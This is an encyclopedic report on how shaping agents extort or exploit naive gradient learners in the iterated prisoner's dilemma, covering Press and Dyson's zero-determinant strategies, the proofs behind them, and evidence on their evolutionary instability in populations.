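# Extortion and exploitation of naive learners by shaping agents

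## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and learners that follow only their own payoff

The extortion and exploitation of naive learners, a subject in game theory and multi-agent machine learning, concerns pairs of agents that interact repeatedly. One agent learns from the interactions, and its partner knows this and uses it to get the learner to keep cooperating for a small return. Researchers know two ways to do this. The partner can commit to a fixed rule under which cooperating is the learner's best reply, although most of the gain goes to the partner. The learner still ends up better off than if both had refused to cooperate. Alternatively, the partner can keep changing its behaviour, so that the learner is always adapting to behaviour the partner has already abandoned. The learner can then end up worse off than under mutual refusal. Most of the theory and many of the experiments use one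 small game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the story about prison sentences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give the two conditions that make the game interesting, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, and the most common values in the literature, (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0). The rest of this report mainly uses these values.

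When the game is played once, defecting always earns more than cooperating: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who each reason correctly therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In the repeated game, the condition 2R > T + S ensures that players do better by both cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn them an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3.

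In a repeated game, a player can make its present move depend on what its partner did before. A current move can then reward or punish an earlier one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains. A player who expects to meet the same partner again therefore has a reason to cooperate now. But if both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. The threat of later defection then can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot anticipate how often they will meet. According to the folk theorem, a repeated game with a long enough horizon has a vast number of equilibria, some cooperative, some not, and many of them lopsided.

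Machine-learning papers mostly use other payoffs for the same game. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, set (T, R, P, S) to (0, −1, −2, −3), like years in prison. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use (2, 1, 0, −1). A score therefore can't be interpreted without its own R and P. Zero is the best possible result for Foerster and Lu, the mutual-defection result for Meulemans, and the worst possible result on the conventional scale. Subtracting P from a score and dividing by R − P sets mutual defection to 0 and full cooperation to 1. This makes the two machine-learning scales identical, since they differ only by a shift of two points, but it doesn't make them fully comparable with the conventional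 scale. Their payoffs are evenly spaced, whereas on the conventional scale the step from R up to T is twice the step from S up to P.

### Strategies that remember one round

Most of the theory of the repeated game uses *memory-one strategies*, which depend only on the previous round, although a strategy could depend on the whole history of play. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated; I cooperated and my partner defected; I defected and my partner cooperated; both defected. In that order, always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1) and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). *Tit for tat*, which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0), usually with cooperation as the opening move.

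Two memory-one strategies together generally determine both players' long-run average payoffs. Call the players X and Y, with cooperation probabilities p₁ to p₄ and q₁ to q₄, and suppose that in the last round X cooperated and Y defected. X now cooperates with probability p₂. Y, who defected while its partner cooperated, now cooperates with probability q₃. The next round is then mutual cooperation with probability p₂q₃, cooperation by X alone with probability p₂(1 − q₃), cooperation by Y alone with probability (1 − p₂)q₃, and mutual defection with probability (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃). Repeating this for the other three outcomes gives a four-by-four table of transition probabilities, which defines a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Over many rounds, the frequencies of the four outcomes generally settle to fixed values. X's average payoff is the sum of R, S,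 T and P weighted by the frequencies of mutual cooperation, cooperation by X alone, cooperation by Y alone and mutual defection, respectively. Y's average is the same sum with S and T exchanged.

The average payoffs are easy to calculate by hand when the partner, Y, ignores history and cooperates in every round with the same probability y. If X plays tit for tat, X's move is Y's previous move, so the two moves in any round are independent and each is a cooperation with probability y. Mutual cooperation then has frequency y², each of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates has frequency y(1 − y), and mutual defection has frequency (1 − y)². On the conventional payoffs, both players average 1 + 3y − y². Y averages 5 − 2y if X always cooperates and 1 − y if X always defects.

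| X's strategy | Y's average at y = 0 | at y = ½ | at y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |

Y's payoffs against the two unconditional strategies are very different, but both strategies give Y an incentive to cooperate less. Only tit for tat makes Y's payoff rise as Y cooperates more. A player who wants to teach a partner to cooperate therefore has to use a conditional strategy.

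When probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, the long-run average payoff can depend on the first move. For example, two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if both open with cooperation and defect forever if both open with defection. Foerster and colleagues handle this by discounting later rounds and adding a fifth probability for the opening move, while others keep every probability slightly away from 0 and 1.

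For some purposes, it is enough to study strategies that remember only the last round. Press and Dyson proved that if X uses such a strategy, then for any longer-memory strategy Y might use, some memory-one strategy would give exactly the same scores, so Y gains nothing from the extra memory. But the proof requires X's rule to stay fixed. If X's four probabilities change with experience, they reflect its whole past, and a partner who tracks those changes may be able to exploit them.

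### The naive learner

A *naive learner* is an agent that adjusts its own policy to raise its own payoff and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Its update is

new policy = old policy + step size × gradient of its own payoff,

with the other player's policy held at its present value. For a memory-one player the policy is the list of cooperation probabilities, and the gradient is the list of slopes: how fast the player's own payoff would rise if it nudged each probability upwards. Foerster and colleagues write the rule as θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²), where θ¹ and θ² are the two policies, V¹ is the first player's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to θ¹ only. When the learner cannot calculate the slope, it estimates it from play. Lu and colleagues describe the assumption behind the rule in terms of episodes, stretches of play between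 updates: the naive learner takes the others to be static from one episode to the next. Press and Dyson had much the same creature in mind under the name "evolutionary player", one that climbs its own score and gives no thought to its opponent's score or strategy.

Following only one's own payoff is a sensible way to improve if the partner is fixed, but it can leave both players worse off if the partner is learning too. Suppose two naive learners each have a single probability of cooperating, which starts at ½. On the conventional payoffs, a player who cooperates with probability y against a partner who cooperates with probability x averages 1 + 4x − y − xy. The slope in y is −(1 + x), which is negative whatever the partner does. With a step size of 0.1, each learner moves from 0.50 to 0.35. This would have raised its average from 2.25 to about 2.48 if its partner had not changed, but because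 both moved, each now gets 1.93. Three more updates take both probabilities to zero, where each learner earns 1, even though every update would have raised the learner's average against a fixed partner.

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves that if both players in any two-player, two-action game follow the gradient of their own expected payoff, their average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so the learners' average payoffs approach what they would get by both defecting.

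Learners with conditional strategies can also fail to reach cooperation, even though mutual tit for tat is also an equilibrium of the repeated game and gives everyone a higher payoff. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows why, using a version of the dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner a larger benefit b, and players respond only to the partner's last move. A player's degree of reciprocity is how much likelier it is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. It is 1 for tit for tat and 0 for always cooperating or always defecting. Each extra cooperation costs a player c and returns b times the partner's reciprocity, so cooperating more raises the player's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Below that threshold, every component of the gradient points towards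 defection. If c/b is one half, a partner whose two cooperation probabilities are drawn uniformly at random exceeds the threshold one time in eight.

The naive update also gives a learner no incentive to become a reciprocal partner. Reciprocity is valuable mainly because it makes cooperation more rewarding for the other player, who then learns to cooperate. This benefit comes from the other player's future updates, which the naive gradient leaves out.

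Experiments agree with the theory. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners received an average payoff of −1.98 per round, where mutual defection gives −2. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found the same pattern with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, each to maximise its own return over 20-round games. Across five runs, both copies ended with a payoff of 1.00, which is the mutual-defection payoff in their version of the game. This is a clean test of the learning rule, but it is weak evidence of how a large model would negotiate, because the model is small and chose between only two tokens.

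The clearest exception to the rule occurs in large populations. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each updating against the whole population. When all had the same step size, the population ended in unconditional defection. When step sizes varied widely, it settled on generous tit for tat, which reliably returns cooperation and forgives a defection some of the time. This happened because slow learners who began with high reciprocity still had it after the fast ones had stopped forgiving. Random noise in the updates had a similar effect in a population but not in an isolated pair, the setting for most work on exploitation.

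A partner can steer a learner of this kind, because the partner's behaviour sets the slope that the learner's next policy depends on. A *shaper* is an agent that chooses its behaviour to influence how the other agent learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, whether the learner gains or loses by it.

Teaching a defector to reciprocate is a form of shaping, and it may raise both players' payoffs. Shaping becomes *exploitation*, in the sense used here, when the shaper gains by steering the learner to a lower payoff than it would get from fair cooperation.

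### What people believed before 2012

For about three decades, the repeated prisoner's dilemma had a reputation as a game that nice strategies win. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit programs to a computer tournament. Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won both that tournament and a second one. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* traces the champions that followed, from generous tit for tat to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. All of these strategies were largely cooperative. Tit for tat also cannot outscore its opponent, because it defects on a cooperating partner only after that partner has defected on it, so the two scores come out equal over a long match.

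Press and Dyson report that people generally assumed no simple strategy would let one player enforce a claim to an unfair share. They add that someone who knew of only one strategy that ties one player's score to the other's, tit for tat, could easily have concluded that any such tie must be fair.

Game theorists already knew that unequal outcomes could be stable. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* makes this point against the more excited accounts of Press and Dyson's 2012 result, noting that one player gets more than the other in most of the equilibria that the folk theorem supplies. But an equilibrium is a property of two strategies together. An unequal one holds if both players are already keeping to it, and gives neither a way to impose it on a partner who is doing something else. Nobody seems to have expected that a rule with only four numbers in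 it could fix the terms of the split whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson found such a rule and named it a zero-determinant strategy.

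## 2012: Press and Dyson show that one player can enforce an unfair split

William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and the physicist Freeman Dyson published their result in June 2012. They rewrote the long-run average payoffs of two memory-one players, X and Y, in a form that separates what each controls.

### How the determinant vanishes

Let M be the four-by-four table of transition probabilities, and let v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) be the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes: both cooperated, only X cooperated, only Y cooperated, and both defected. Playing one more round leaves these frequencies unchanged, so vM = v, or v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. The determinant of M − I is therefore zero. Deleting the last column of M − I and then each row in turn, with the others kept, gives four three-by-three matrices. By Cramer's rule,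 their determinants, with alternating signs, are proportional to v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄.

Now take any four numbers f = (f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄), one for each outcome. The sum v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄ is proportional to the determinant of M − I with f in place of the last column. Adding one column to another doesn't change a determinant, so Press and Dyson added the first column to the second and to the third. This gives the following matrix:

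| Last round | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| X alone cooperated | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| Y alone cooperated | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| Both defected | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

Column 2 contains only X's probabilities, and column 3 only Y's.

Write D(f) for the determinant of this matrix. The frequencies must add up to 1, so each average payoff is a ratio:

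s_X = D(S_X) / D(1) and s_Y = D(S_Y) / D(1),

where S_X = (R, S, T, P) lists X's payoffs, S_Y = (R, T, S, P) lists Y's, and 1 stands for (1, 1, 1, 1). The division fails only when D(1) = 0, which happens when the long-run frequencies depend on the opening moves. A determinant is linear in each of its columns, so for any three numbers α, β and γ,

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = D(αS_X + βS_Y + γ1) / D(1).

Suppose X chooses its four probabilities so that column 2 equals αS_X + βS_Y + γ1. Columns 2 and 4 of the numerator are then identical, so its determinant is zero and αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0, whatever Y does. Press and Dyson therefore called these strategies zero-determinant (ZD).

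### A proof that counts switches

A simpler proof came within months from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, and Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, restated it in a few lines. X cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. So in a match of any length, the number of times X switches from cooperation to defection and the number of times it switches back differ by at most one. In the long run the two kinds of switch are equally frequent:

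(1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

Moving everything to one side shows that the products of the matching entries of v and column 2 add up to zero. If column 2 equals αS_X + βS_Y + γ1, this sum equals αs_X + βs_Y + γ, so αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

The argument doesn't depend on any assumption about Y. The relation holds even if Y remembers the whole match, changes its plan every round, or cares about something other than its payoff.

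### What a player can and cannot fix

X's four numbers have to be probabilities, which rules out many relations. One that survives has α = 0, so that the equation contains only Y's score. X can choose p₁ and p₄, and the other two probabilities follow:

p₂ = [p₁(T − P) − (1 + p₄)(T − R)] / (R − P)

p₃ = [(1 − p₁)(P − S) + p₄(R − S)] / (R − P)

Y then averages

s_Y = [(1 − p₁)P + p₄R] / [(1 − p₁) + p₄].

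This is a weighted average of P and R, so X can set Y's score to any value from P to R, but no other. Game theorists call these strategies *equalizers*. With the conventional payoffs, for example, (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds Y's average score at exactly 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and Y averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, and Y averages ⅔ × 3 = 2. X averages 0.75 in the first case and 3.67 in the second.

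X cannot fix its own score in the same way. With β = 0, the equations require p₂ to be at least 1 and p₃ to be at most 0, and only the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0) meets both conditions. A player using it repeats its opening move forever, which does not fix its score.

Akin notes that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had described equalizers in 1997, which Press and Dyson didn't realise. A single equalizer gives Y no reason to do one thing rather than another, but X can reward whatever behaviour it likes by switching between equalizers. Press and Dyson suggest that X could guide Y's learning by tying Y's score to some arbitrary property of Y's last 1,000 moves. This is already opponent shaping by a changing policy. They add that X should change its strategy only slowly, because it needs many rounds to see what Y is doing.

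### Extortion by a factor of three

An extortionate strategy enforces s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), where χ is the extortion factor. To get this relation, X sets column 2 equal to φ[(S_X − P1) − χ(S_Y − P1)], where φ is a positive number that sets how readily X switches between cooperation and defection. The probabilities are

p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)

p₂ = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]

p₃ = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]

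p₄ = 0.

These formulas include a correction to the printed version from *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014). The correction makes no difference on the conventional payoffs. On those payoffs, the strategy is (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0), and φ can be any value above 0 up to and including 1/(4χ + 1). An extortionate strategy therefore exists for every χ, however large.

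For χ = 3, the upper limit on φ is 1/13. Press and Dyson took the midpoint, 1/26. The next table shows how each probability is calculated. A player's gain is their payoff minus P, and the balance is X's gain minus three times Y's.

| Last round | X's gain | Y's gain | Balance | Balance ÷ 26 | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
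| X alone cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y alone cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balance is X's gain in a round minus three times Y's gain. It is always negative after X cooperates, and X then switches to defection with a probability proportional to the shortfall. If X defects while Y cooperates, the balance is positive, and X returns to cooperation with a probability proportional to the surplus. Mutual defection makes the balance zero, and X keeps defecting until Y cooperates.

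Suppose Y cooperates in every round. Then either both players cooperate or only Y does. If X cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds, then x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above P are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of exactly three to one.

Y cannot improve on this by cooperating less. If Y never cooperates, both players get 1. If Y cooperates at random in half the rounds, it averages 1.52 and X averages 2.56, so X's gain above 1 is still three times Y's.

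Starting from mutual defection, Y gains on average by cooperating even once. Y loses one point in that round, since it gets 0 instead of 1. With probability 7/26, X responds by cooperating, and if Y has gone back to defecting, X's cooperation lasts two rounds on average. Y gains four points in each of those rounds, so its expected gain is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points, which is more than the one point it lost. A learner that starts from permanent defection and follows only its own payoff will therefore move towards cooperation.

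Raising χ gives X a higher score, but each further increase adds less. If Y cooperates fully, the average scores under the conventional payoffs are s_X = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and s_Y = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| χ | X's average | Y's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Limit as χ grows | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

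As χ grows without bound, X's average approaches 13/3 and Y's approaches 1, which Y could get by always defecting, so Y's incentive to cooperate shrinks toward zero. The expected net return on a lone cooperation after mutual defection is 15/(4χ + 1) points, which is 1.15 at χ = 3, 0.37 at χ = 10 and 0.04 at χ = 100. A learner that has to estimate its payoffs from a limited number of rounds could easily miss such a small gain, so an extortioner has a selfish reason to leave its victim something. The players' combined score also falls as χ rises, because X gets its larger share by defecting when Y cooperates, and such a round yields five points in total instead of the six from mutual cooperation.

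### Why a longer memory doesn't help

Press and Dyson's proof that Y gains nothing from a longer memory rests on an averaging argument. The rounds of a long match fall into four groups, according to the outcome of the previous round. After mutual cooperation, Y might cooperate 80 per cent of the time, for reasons that may go back hundreds of rounds. X looks only at the last round, so within this group its move is independent of those reasons. A partner that cooperated with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, and matched Y's frequencies in the other three groups, would produce each outcome as often as Y does, so each player's score would be unchanged.

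Press and Dyson also prove that the relation between the scores still holds when player Y changes strategy from move to move to try to keep the Markov chain from reaching a steady state. The proof uses the same averaging.

The theorem applies to play against one fixed partner, and longer memory can be valuable in other settings. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated populations in which pairs drawn from 164 strategies competed to take over. Players with long memories did better than many strategies that excel in two-player matches. A player in a population meets many kinds of partner, and a long memory helps it tell them apart.

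### Every uphill path leads to the same place

The best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate, but a naive learner, which improves in small steps, might get stuck at a strategy that only a large change would improve. Press and Dyson tested this numerically. X played a fixed extortionate strategy with χ = 5, while Y started from always defecting and made small changes that raised its own payoff. A learner may find some of its four probabilities easier to change than others, so they ran the test ten times, weighting the probabilities differently each time. In all ten runs the scores reached the maximum, 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, and many more unpublished runs ended the same way. They conjectured that a path to these scores always exists, but did not prove it.

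Chen and Zinger proved that every path Y can take by improving its score leads to the maximum, so X doesn't need Y to follow a particular one. They calculated how Y's score changes as each of its four cooperation probabilities rises. Each rate of change has the sign of a product of factors that are linear in each of the other three probabilities. Such factors take their extreme values when those probabilities are all 0 or 1, so it was enough to check these eight cases. Against a ZD strategy with χ of at least 1, raising a cooperation probability never lowers Y's score, and whenever the score is below its maximum, raising at least one of the probabilities increases it. Y therefore can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. Chen and Zinger also give examples of other strategies for X against which Y lowers both players' scores by cooperating more.

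Y need not end up cooperating unconditionally. In the χ = 3 example, Y must end up cooperating after any round in which it cooperated, whether X cooperated or defected. Its other two probabilities apply only after Y has defected. Since Y no longer defects, they are never used and can stay at their earlier values.

The theorem requires 2P < S + T < 2R, which the conventional payoffs satisfy. X must keep its strategy fixed, and Y's score must keep rising until Y can no longer improve it, without slowing so much that Y never reaches that point. A program that learns from samples of play meets these conditions only roughly, because noise will sometimes move it to a strategy that scores worse. But the theorem rules out the most obvious way the learner might have escaped, which was by happening to improve along a path that suits the extortioner less.

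It also applies to fair strategies and to generous ones, whose users bear the larger share of any shortfall below R. A well-meaning X can therefore lead the same naive learner, with the same learning rule, to full cooperation at 3 points each. X alone decides whether the learner ends with 3 points or 1.91. Even 1.91 is nearly twice the 1 point that two naive learners with unconditional policies each get in the end.

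### The ultimatum

Press and Dyson claim that Y can do better only if it has a *theory of mind* about X, meaning that it understands that X has its own strategy and might change it in response to Y's play. Y can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that X will accept a smaller share.

This turns the repeated dilemma into an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. At χ = 3, a Y that defects forever gives up 0.91 points a round and deprives X of 2.73. Raising χ reduces Y's loss from refusing and increases X's, so a greedy extortioner is easier to punish than a moderate one. People in laboratory experiments often do refuse. Press and Dyson advise X to find out which kind of partner it has. If Y only adjusts its play to raise its own payoff,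 X can leave its strategy running unattended. If Y might be holding out, X should keep watching and perhaps lower χ, even to 1.

If both players know about ZD strategies, each can set the other's score to R. Neither can then gain by defecting, because neither can affect its own score.

The ultimatum is hard to combine with the theorem. A commenter under a LessWrong post by teageegeepea objected that a player who switches to another ZD strategy after 100 disappointing moves is really playing a non-ZD strategy with a 100-move memory. The theorem's guarantee holds for an X that never reconsiders. Y can't bargain with that X, so insight doesn't help Y, whose best reply is the same cooperation that a naive learner would eventually reach. If X does reconsider, it loses the guarantee, and Y's refusal can work. Refusal doesn't require a theory of mind, because a Y that kept defecting out of inertia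 would put the same pressure on X as one that had thought the matter through. Y's prospects therefore depend more on which player is readier to change than on how clever Y is.

### What "dominate" means here

The title of Press and Dyson's paper describes strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and some readers thought this overturned the lessons of Axelrod's tournaments. Poundstone, in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, concluded that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, dropped the word "evolutionary" and wrote that extortion can dominate any opponent, although they also described how it fails when players copy success. The mathematician Mike Shulman (July 2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*,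 called Press and Dyson's paper groundbreaking but complained of hype and misinterpretation.

In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Extortion does not dominate always defecting, which earns 5 against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, while the χ = 3 strategy averages 3.73. Nor does it dominate always cooperating, which earns 3 against tit for tat, while extortion ends up earning 1. Tit for tat forces the two scores to be equal and extortion forces X's gain to be three times Y's, so neither player can gain anything and the match ends in permanent mutual defection at 1 point each. Tournament results support the same conclusion. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found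 none that did well across diverse settings.

The word is more accurate if it means outscoring the partner, since an extortioner never averages less than its partner as long as S + T exceeds 2P. But that isn't new either, because the same is true of a player who always defects. Extortion is new because it also gives the partner a reason to cooperate, which creates gains for the extortioner to take the larger share of.

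According to *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015), some economists were unimpressed for a different reason. They thought the folk theorem's threat of permanent defection could already secure an unequal split, and that Press and Dyson had merely found memory-one strategies with a similar power. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the folk theorem assumes a partner who maximises its payoff, whereas a ZD strategy enforces its relation between the players' payoffs without that assumption. This is right, but X only does well out of the relation if Y cooperates, and for that Y has to care about its own payoff.

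Although the relation assumes endless play, it is nearly exact in any long match, because the number of times X switches from cooperation to defection differs by at most one from the number of times it switches back. With the χ = 3 strategy above, the expected gap between X's average gain and three times Y's is at most 26/N after N rounds, or 0.26 after 100. A known last round would still undo cooperation with a partner who can count rounds, but a memory-one learner cannot exploit it, because its policy does not depend on the round number.

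Hilbe and colleagues also analyzed matches in which each round is followed by another with a fixed probability. The higher that probability, the more relations a player can enforce. On the conventional payoffs, their conditions imply that X can enforce a threefold share by opening with a defection if and only if the chance of another round is at least 9/13, an average of 3¼ rounds per match. Milder extortion needs longer matches. With χ = 1.5, the chance must be at least 6/7, an average of seven rounds, and X can enforce equal scores only if play is endless. The enforced shares are averages over many matches, and a learner would need a great many matches to learn to cooperate.

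Readers have misunderstood the word "evolutionary" in the title more than they have the horizon. Press and Dyson used it to mean a single learner, and they noted that Darwinian evolution in a population is different. Chen and Zinger wrote "adapting" instead to avoid the confusion. In a population, a successful extortioner soon has imitators or offspring, and it has to play against them too. When two extortioners meet, each demands a multiple of the other's gain, so both demands can be met only if neither player gains anything.

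## 2012 to 2015: Extortion fails to last in evolving populations

In models of evolving populations, a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than average and rarer if it earns less. Extortioners gain nothing from each other, so extortion can die out even when they outscore the other players they meet.

### What the strategies earn against one another

The extortioner's natural rival is a *generous* ZD strategy, whose user accepts a multiple of its partner's shortfall below R. With a factor of 3, the generous player's score s_G and its partner's score s_Y satisfy

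3 − s_G = 3(3 − s_Y).

On the conventional payoffs, the probabilities that enforce this are (1, 1 − 9φ, 11φ, 4φ), where 0 < φ ≤ 1/11. A generous player always cooperates after mutual cooperation. After mutual defection, it cooperates with probability 4φ, whereas an extortioner always defects.

When the χ = 3 extortioner meets this generous player, both relations hold. If e is the extortioner's average payoff and g is the generous player's, then e − 1 = 3(g − 1) and 3 − g = 3(3 − e), so e = 2.5 and g = 1.5. Two generous players satisfy both of their relations only when each averages 3 points. The other entries in the table below come from the same arithmetic, not from a published table. Each entry is the average payoff of the strategy on the left against the strategy at the top.

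| | Extortioner | Generous | Tit for tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner (χ = 3) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Generous (factor 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 2.23 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Tit for tat scores 3 against itself when both players open with cooperation and never make mistakes. Rare mistakes lower this score to 2.25.

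A rare newcomer to a large population plays almost entirely against the residents. It can invade if it earns more against them than they earn against each other, so the relevant payoffs are in the same column. Extortioners earn 1 against each other. Generous players earn 1.5 against extortioners and full cooperators earn 1.91, so both can invade. Tit for tat and always defect also earn 1 against extortioners, so they can spread only by chance.

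Extortioners can invade a population of full cooperators because they score 3.73 against a cooperator, while cooperators score 3 against each other. Full cooperators can also invade extortioners, so the two settle into a stable mixture in which four ninths of the players extort. Extortioners can't invade a population of generous players, because they would score 2.5 where generous players score 3. In a large population, generous players average half a point more than extortioners in any mixture of the two, even though the extortioner outscores the generous player by one point in every match between them.

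### Extortion is never evolutionarily stable

The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone uses it, selection works against any rare alternative. The alternative must either earn less against the residents than they earn against each other, or earn the same but do worse against itself than the residents do against it. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) pointed out that extortion fails this test at every finite χ, because extortioners earn P from each other while a full cooperator earns more than P from them.

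Adami and Hintze tested an equalizer, the strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds any partner to an average of exactly 2 points a round. It beats win-stay, lose-shift in direct play, averaging 27/11, or about 2.45. But two equalizers earn only 2 points each when they meet, while two players of win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 each. Adami and Hintze first used replicator equations, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average. Win-stay, lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting mixture they tried, even when 90 per cent of the population were equalizers. Because the equations assume endless matches and an infinite population, Adami and Hintze also simulated 1,024 agents playing finite matches, and the shares changed in much the same way.

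They then let the strategies mutate. Each simulation began with only equalizers, and each probability had a 1 per cent chance of changing to a random value when an agent reproduced. Within about 500 generations, the equalizers had evolved into a forgiving cooperator that cooperates after mutual defection almost half the time. Without mutation, the equalizer would have narrowly beaten this cooperator, with 2.125 points to the 2.11 that the cooperators earn from each other. It lost because a ZD strategy requires an exact relation among its four probabilities, which almost any random mutation breaks.

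Extortioners and equalizers would score better against their own kind if they recognised it and cooperated. Adami and Hintze gave their equalizer a tag that let it do this, and it could then take over a population of unconditional defectors once its share exceeded 20 per cent. But defectors can evolve recognition too. If they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, the tagged equalizer needs a share of more than 69 per cent. On the payoffs in the table above, a tagged χ = 3 extortioner would do somewhat better. It would outscore ordinary defectors at any share, because it loses nothing to them, but it would still need more than half the population to outscore defectors that recognise each other.

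Other strategies can also copy the tag. A player with a long enough memory could recognise its own kind by behaviour instead, but a mutant that behaved nearly the same way could exploit this. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

### A way out of mutual defection

Extortion can still influence where a population ends up. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013; preprint 2012) uses a version of the dilemma in which cooperating has a cost c to the player and gives the other player a benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares its average payoff with another player's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. Occasionally a player switches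 to a random strategy.

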